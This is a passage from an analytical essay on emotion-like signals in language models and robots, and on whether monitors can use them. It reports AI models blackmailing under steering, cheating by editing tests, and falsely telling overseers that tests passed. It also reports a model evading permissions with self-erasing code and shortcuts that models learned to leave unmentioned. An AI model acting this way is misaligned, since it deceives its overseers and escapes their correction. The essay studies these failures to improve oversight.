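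With 18 runs per condition, the card-game experiment could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more, so it could have missed smaller effects. It probably would have detected effects as large as those on shopping. The results may differ because a shopping agent chooses soon after reading the distressing passage, whereas the card player goes on to see many rounds of wins and losses. If emotion vectors follow whatever matters for the current text, as Sofroniew and colleagues found, the passage should affect the card player less as the game goes on.

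### Are these signals emotions?

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross think the Anthropic researchers have found representations of emotion concepts rather than working emotions. In their view, emotions interpret a situation in light of what matters to the individual and reorganise how the individual responds. For as long as fear lasts, a person's attention is narrower, they make decisions faster, and they are more motivated to escape.

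They grant that Claude partly performs the first function, but they doubt that a consistent vector for each emotion is evidence of an emotion, because brain studies have found no consistent pattern of regional activity for fear or anger. They think the evidence for the second function is even weaker. The model performs the same sequence of computations however active the emotion vector is, so they see no narrowing of attention, faster decisions or lasting change in motivation. The vectors alter the output much as any other feature of the context would.

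Steering changes a language model's internal activity, which affects how much it attends to each earlier word, even though the sequence of computations is fixed. A model can also write more or less reasoning before it acts, which changes how quickly it decides. Ho and colleagues saw such a change in one agent, which committed early under anger. In Berg and Kaiser's experiments, hidden traces remained after the steering ended. But these findings come from different models, and nobody has shown that one signal in one model changes attention, speed and motivation together, which is the evidence Goldenberg and Gross ask for.

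The blackmail rate is just as worrying if "desperate" is only a concept, but the critique matters more for predicting how a model will behave. If the vectors were emotions in the full sense, a designer could expect a frightened model to behave broadly like a frightened animal, looking for threats and avoiding them. If they are concepts with some influence on the next words, the designer has to test each effect separately, and a fear vector may lead the model to write a story about caution as easily as to act cautiously.

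### Does steering show what happens in normal use?

Steering shows what a signal can do when researchers artificially change it, which may be very different from what it usually does. The changes are often large. In the preference experiment, the added vector was half as large as the model's typical internal activity, and Tagliabue and colleagues chose layers where the pain vector was about 0.6 times as large as that activity.

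The blackmail figures don't show how much desperation contributes to blackmail in unsteered runs, because the steering result would be the same whether it contributed a lot or a little. Suppose desperation is naturally as strong as under steering in a tenth of runs, and the model blackmails in 72 per cent of those. To give the overall rate of 22 per cent, it must blackmail in about 16 per cent of the other runs, and the desperate runs account for about a third of all the blackmail. If desperation is that strong in only one run in a hundred, the desperate runs account for about 3 per cent.

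Recordings from unsteered runs provide limited evidence that emotion-like representations affect behavior. The "desperate" vector spiked as the model decided on blackmail and rose with each failed attempt at a programming task. But a model that has failed several times also has fewer honest options left, and that alone could lead it to cheat.

For the pain direction, there is more direct evidence that normal use differs from adding a vector. Tagliabue and colleagues took 140 conversations in which a user insults, dismisses or manipulates the model, and offered the button that deletes a family's photos without adding any vector. Conversations like these activate the pain direction, yet the model chose the button in none of 560 first choices. Deleting the photos is an extreme act, so the model might have chosen a less harmful button. They also removed the pain direction, which hardly changed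 the replies to hostile users in 24 of the 25 models, although those replies had shown little distress to begin with.

A better test would run the model on hard programming tasks without steering, then repeat those tasks while holding the "desperate" vector at its usual level whenever failures would have raised it. Any drop in cheating would measure how much natural desperation contributes to it. Some tasks should be solvable without cheating, to check that the model doesn't just stop trying. The same method would work for nervousness, by preventing its natural rises and counting both harmful actions and finished tasks. If harmful actions increased while task completion stayed the same, this emotion-like signal would have been making the model more cautious in normal use.

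## Do affect-like signals make an agent easier or harder to read and predict?

Suppose a delivery robot is calm half the time and afraid half the time. At a road crossing it proceeds with probability 0.95 when calm and 0.05 when afraid. A bystander who can't tell which state the robot is in will see it proceed half the time (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05), and so is as uncertain as before a fair coin toss. Information theory calls this amount of uncertainty one *bit*. An engineer who can see the signal faces only the *conditional entropy*:

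H(A | S) = −Σ p(s) × Σ p(a | s) × log₂ p(a | s)

Here s runs over the states of the signal and a over the possible actions. The inner sum is the same for both states, 0.95 × log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 × log₂ 0.05, so the result is about 0.29 bits. The bystander's best guess is wrong 50% of the time, and the engineer's is wrong 5% of the time.

The robot is more predictable to the engineer because it is more transparent, but a transparent robot can still be unpredictable. If it decided by tossing a coin, the engineer could read every cause of its behaviour up to the toss and still have one bit of uncertainty about what it would do. The gauge also has to be accurate. If it shows the wrong state one time in five, the engineer's uncertainty rises to 0.78 bits, and the gauge removes less than a third of the uncertainty that a perfect one would.

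A robot with no fear that always proceeded with probability 0.95 would leave everyone with 0.29 bits of uncertainty, with or without a gauge. In this example, fear makes the robot less predictable, and the gauge offsets this only for people who can see it. The lost predictability may be acceptable if the fear keeps the robot out of traffic. The loss is also smaller if fear follows something visible, such as an approaching lorry, because bystanders can then use the lorry to predict what the robot will do.

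Bystanders have more trouble predicting the robot when its fear comes from a near miss in another street. However, people who have been watching for a while can predict it better if its state tends to persist. If the state stays the same from one crossing to the next nine times in ten, someone who saw the robot proceed at the last crossing can expect it to proceed at this one with probability 0.82, which leaves 0.67 bits of uncertainty. If the state changed at random between crossings, the last action would not help them, and they would face one bit of uncertainty, as a newcomer does in both cases.

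### Fear as a gauge

The main argument for a single fear reading is that an overseer can log it, plot it along a route and set an alarm on it. They can also check whether it tracks real danger by sorting past readings into ten bands and counting how often a collision followed within a few seconds. If collisions are no more common after the highest readings than after the lowest, the signal is useless as an alarm. An overseer would struggle to run this check on thousands of separate numbers inside a network. But one number is not always enough. SAGE's handover threshold changes with recent surprise, so its overseer needs to see both the fear reading and the threshold.

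The "Insight" signal of Hilpert and colleagues showed learning that someone watching only the agent's behaviour would have missed. They began with 816 statements people had made about learning agents. These observers often mistook exploration for randomness, or concluded from failures that the agent wasn't learning. In the simulated cleaning task, Insight peaked highest in the first 2,400 steps, before the robot's rate of reward visibly improved. The rate levelled off at around step 2,500, but Insight continued in shrinking waves as the robot refined its estimates.

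This is good evidence that the signal tracks learning, although some agreement is inevitable because Insight is an average of the learning corrections. Hilpert and colleagues haven't yet tested whether teachers understand the signal or teach better with it.

### Robots that express what they are learning

Joost Broekens's *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion* (2018) treats emotions as expressions of the prediction error δ. Broekens expected robots that displayed these emotions to be easier for users to understand. In a later position paper, Broekens and Mohamed Chetouani argued that a robot's lack of transparency may also harm its learning, because a confused teacher gives poor feedback.

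Matarese and Sciutti (2020), in *Towards Transparency of TD-RL Robotic Systems with a Human Teacher*, compared mechanical and expressive behaviour in the humanoid robot iCub with 23 people. The robot had to learn a sequence of choices from a row of five coloured balls, and people rated its choices with a joystick. In the mechanical sessions, it only pointed. In the expressive sessions, its face reacted to the prediction error, it looked at a ball before pointing to it, and it waved its hand in mid-air when uncertain.

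People gave feedback earlier when the robot was expressive. They typically started halfway through the mechanical robot's pointing movement, but they were already responding to the expressive robot when it looked at the ball. They also tended to give negative feedback while the expressive robot hesitated, more strongly when it was about to choose wrongly.

This is a measured gain in predictability, but the emotion may have contributed little to it. A glance at a ball directly reveals the next choice, and Matarese and Sciutti conclude that the anticipatory gaze was enough for people to understand the robot's intentions. They did not test the face without the gaze. They also don't report whether the earlier feedback helped the robot learn, the benefit Broekens and Chetouani had predicted.

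The expressive behaviour also led people to credit the robot with more ability to feel pleasure (p = 0.002) and joy (p = 0.0001) on questionnaires. Nothing in the experiment suggests that it could feel either. An overseer who believes that a robot feels joy may expect it to behave like a joyful person, though nothing in its learning rule supports that expectation.

Hilpert and colleagues warn that people may trust a robot too much because its signals look emotional, and that a designer could use displays of distress or satisfaction to extract more feedback from people. They propose tying the display closely to the learning process, which should prevent invented signals but can't control how people interpret genuine ones.

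A robot's display can also stop matching its internal signals. *Emo-H2A* (2026) describes a robot face driven directly, word by word, by a language model's internal activity. Readings of that activity correlated with standard emotional ratings of words across six models, in English and Chinese, and changed with the situation even when the wording stayed the same. The robot's designers plan an optional stage that could soften, delay or switch off the expression, because showing every internal state can be socially inappropriate. That seems reasonable for a companion robot, but a calm face would then be weak evidence of a calm reading, and an overseer would need a log of the signal before it was altered.

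### What one number leaves out

Insight, averaged over five steps, ignores whether each surprise was good or bad:

Insight = (|δ₁| + |δ₂| + |δ₃| + |δ₄| + |δ₅|) / 5

Early in training, when all estimates are zero, breaking a vase gives a δ of −1 and reaching the exit gives +1. If nothing else has happened in the last five steps, both produce an Insight of 0.2, and so do two patches of dirt. Hilpert and colleagues chose this deliberately because good and bad surprises teach the robot equally much. But a teacher who saw only the number couldn't tell whether the robot had reached the exit or broken a vase.

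A fear reading that combines several dangers doesn't show which one caused it to change. If a self-driving car's reading rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the cause might be ice, a cyclist or a dirty sensor, and each calls for a different response. In language models, it may also be unclear whether the reading tracks danger to the model or to someone else. The fear direction that Tagliabue and colleagues found responds to the user's suffering rather than to harm aimed at the model, so an overseer would be wrong to read it as the model's fear for itself.

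It also matters where in the conversation the reading is taken. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic used eight prompts in which the user's tone differed from the tone they expected in the reply, such as a cheerful message about ignoring chest pains. Readings at the end of the user's message had almost no correlation with readings just before Claude's reply (r = 0.11). The later readings predicted the emotional content of the reply much better (r = 0.87) than the earlier ones did (r = 0.59). An overseer who averaged over the whole conversation would mix the two. The test covered only the tone of the next 20 tokens, and a model can do something harmful in any tone.

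Neighbouring emotions may also be hard to separate. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) examined seven open models using 36,308 short texts labelled with 28 emotion categories. When an algorithm grouped the models' internal representations without seeing the labels, the clearest division in every model was into two groups. A reading that mostly reflected this coarse division would poorly distinguish nervousness from desperation, which had opposite effects on blackmail. But finer distinctions can survive within the two groups, and a detector trained on labelled examples might recover them.

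The meaning of a reading can change during training. Early on, high Insight means the robot is learning a lot. Once its behaviour has settled, high Insight mostly means something has surprised it, so Hilpert and colleagues describe the signal as changing from a progress bar into a surprise detector. An operator who would wait after seeing a high value in the first week would therefore have reason to inspect the robot after seeing the same value in the tenth.

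Even late in training, the squares with vases still had high Insight. Hilpert and colleagues call this a "trauma" pattern, but caution against taking the word literally. The learning rule is enough to explain it. Each visit to a square shrinks the correction by a tenth, so after 20 visits to the exit, its correction has fallen to about 0.12. The robot avoids vases, so the second breakage still produces a correction of 0.9. High Insight therefore reflects how rarely the robot has visited a square, as well as how bad the visit was. It could still be useful. For instance, if a robot keeps avoiding an empty corner, someone could check the log and find that an obstacle once stood there. But someone who took "trauma" literally would conclude that vases matter far more to the robot than the exit does.

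The activity of emotion vectors can also drift. According to Anthropic, training Claude Sonnet 4.5 to be an assistant raised the activity of vectors such as "gloomy" and "reflective" and lowered that of intense ones such as "exasperated". An alarm threshold set before that training could therefore be wrong for the trained model.

### Composed text, desperate activity

The most serious problem for an overseer is an agent whose internal state affects its actions but leaves no trace in what it writes. Anthropic found an instance of this when it steered a model working on impossible programming tasks. Steering toward "desperate" made the model cheat more, but in some cases its written reasoning was composed and methodical. Steering away from "calm" increased cheating just as much, but the change was obvious in the model's text, which included outbursts in capital letters and a question about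 whether it was supposed to cheat.

A monitor that checked the text for signs of agitation would have caught the first kind of cheating but missed much of the second, though it might still have detected the cheating itself in the code. The text was an unreliable indicator of the model's state, and the opening example shows how quickly an unreliable indicator becomes less useful.

Anthropic therefore proposes monitoring the emotion vectors during training and in use. A spike in desperation or panic would prompt closer checks of the model's output. Anthropic thinks this might work better than watching for a list of specific bad behaviours, because desperation can arise in many situations that nobody thought to list.

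Other evidence makes an internal gauge more attractive. Developers commonly have one AI agent review another's actions and written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on the institute's pre-release tests of models, that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

### Can an internal reading predict cheating?

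Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test so far in *Breaking Bad*. They adapted the method for finding emotion vectors, using stories about 50 everyday tasks going well or badly. The stories contained no emotional words or cheating. In each of three open models, they found a direction they call "task badness", which has an emotional component but mainly represents how the work is going.

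They then gave the models programming tasks with contradictory tests, which a model can pass only by cheating, for example by editing them. In Qwen3.6-27B, they compared 48 runs that cheated with 48 that did not. Over the ten turns before the model cheated, task badness rose from about 3.8 to 6.1 per cent of the overall size of the model's activity, while it barely changed in the other runs. The two groups separated about five turns before the cheating, which would give an overseer some time to act.

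The size of the rise separated cheating from honest runs with an AUROC of 0.77. This means that in a randomly chosen pair of one cheating and one honest run, the cheating run has the larger rise 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The level of the reading is much less useful, because 73 per cent of the honest runs also reached, at some point, the level at which others cheated. If a developer set an alarm at that level and monitored 1,000 similar runs, 50 of them cheating, it would go off in about 694 honest runs. Even if it also went off in all 50 cheating runs, only about one alarm in 15 would indicate cheating.

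An alarm based on the rise should do better, but 0.77 probably overstates how well it would work in live use. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues knew when each cheat happened and measured the rise up to that turn. With the timing unknown, a live monitor would have to check every turn and would have more chances to raise a false alarm.

More troublingly, task badness fell to 0.8 per cent after Qwen tampered with the tests, close to its level on solvable tasks, but was still 5.6 per cent at the end of honest runs. An overseer who looked only at the final reading would have worried about the honest runs instead of the ones where Qwen cheated.

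The pattern also varied between models, so an alarm tuned on one can't be assumed to work on another. Gemma-4-31B showed the same rise on the impossible tasks, though the difference was smaller. On a set of business assignments where the model could copy a competitor's work, its readings separated the two groups only at the moment of cheating. In GPT-OSS-20B, on programming problems with a planted cheat, task badness was high both in runs that cheated and in runs that failed honestly, so it indicated that a run was in trouble but not whether the model would cheat.

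Lowering the signal also reduced transparency. On one task, subtracting a moderate amount of task badness cut Qwen's cheating from 97 to 39 per cent, and the model kept trying honest fixes for longer. Subtracting twice as much ended the cheating, but in 13 of 20 runs the model repeatedly and falsely told the overseer that the tests had passed, even right after a message that they had failed.

### Is emotion the right thing to read?

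Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that emotion vectors may be a proxy for features of the situation that a model represents, such as how many options remain and whether anyone is watching. On this account, the vectors capture part of this information because people describe such situations in emotional language, but an emotion monitor would miss situational features that have no emotional counterpart.

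Peiris's evidence comes from Anthropic's published assessment of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one episode, the model attempted an impossible proof. The "desperate" vector rose during the honest attempts and fell when the model settled on a trivial trick. "Hopeful" and "satisfied" then rose as it presented an incorrect proof. As with Qwen, the emotion readings became more positive when the work went wrong. In other tests, steering towards pleasant emotions increased destructive actions and steering towards unpleasant ones reduced them, so an alarm that responded only to unpleasant states would have missed the emotions that made destructive actions more common.

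The assessment also describes two cases of concealment. In one, the model got round its permissions with code that erased itself. In the other, it widened a confidence interval so that its answer would look less suspicious. Anthropic analysed both cases with other tools, which detected features related to concealment and strategic manipulation, but reported no emotion readings. Peiris suggests running the emotion vectors on the same episodes. If the vectors show no change while the concealment and manipulation features are active, emotion monitoring would miss some of the behaviour that matters most.

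Peiris also takes the composed text under "desperate" steering as a sign that desperation isn't the real cause, since a truly desperate agent should look desperate. This is less convincing, because desperate people can write calmly and developers train assistants to write in a composed style. But the practical argument doesn't depend on that inference. An overseer needs a reading that predicts harm, and Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues found that subtracting "task badness", which describes the situation more than a feeling, reduced cheating in Qwen more than subtracting desperation did.

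### Does penalising expression teach concealment?

Anthropic warns against training away emotional outbursts if they accompany cheating. Such training may leave the underlying representations in place and teach the model to mask them, and the model could then learn to conceal other things too.

Some evidence supports the first half of the warning. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) told several models to avoid a concept. The models avoided the words for it, but the concept remained easy to detect in their internal activity and still shaped what they wrote. Training might remove more of a concept than an instruction does, because training changes the network itself.

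Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small run, not part of any released model, in which training acted directly on the model's written reasoning. During training, terms related to cheating became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with cheating became 26 per cent more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

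If shortcuts grew in line with those features, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. An overseer relying on the reasoning would have seen an apparent improvement, from 89 shortcuts to 80, while silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled. In a similar run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the mentions stayed about constant, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the change.

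The analogy with emotion holds in one important respect, because in both cases the training acts on the text, which is easier to change than whatever produces the behaviour. A model can lower a penalty on angry or desperate language by choosing other words, just as Google's model could leave the shortcut out of its reasoning.

The comparison between Google's and Anthropic's results is weaker in other respects. Google measured a change that training produced, whereas Anthropic used steering to make a model cheat while its text stayed composed, and nobody had penalised the model for sounding desperate in that experiment. This shows that desperation can act without visible signs, but not that the model had learned to hide it. Emotion might also be easier to hide than a plan, because a complicated shortcut may need written planning, while an emotion vector can affect the next action without any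 words. Finally, Google's figures concern silence about shortcuts in the same kind of task, so they don't test Anthropic's larger worry that masking one thing teaches a model to deceive people about others.

Training on written reasoning does not always backfire. OpenAI's earlier study, *CoT Monitoring*, found that adding a monitor of written reasoning to the reward could make agents more capable and better aligned when the optimisation pressure was low. It is unknown how much pressure is safe to apply to emotional expression.

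A developer could instead penalise the emotion vector itself, but training might then lower the "desperate" reading by shifting the same influence onto directions that the monitor doesn't read. It is safer to keep the monitor's readings out of the training reward and, after each round of training, to check them again on runs whose outcomes are known. Otherwise the readings could stop predicting behaviour while still looking normal. If they were right only half the time, an engineer relying on them would have one bit of uncertainty, the same as the bystander.
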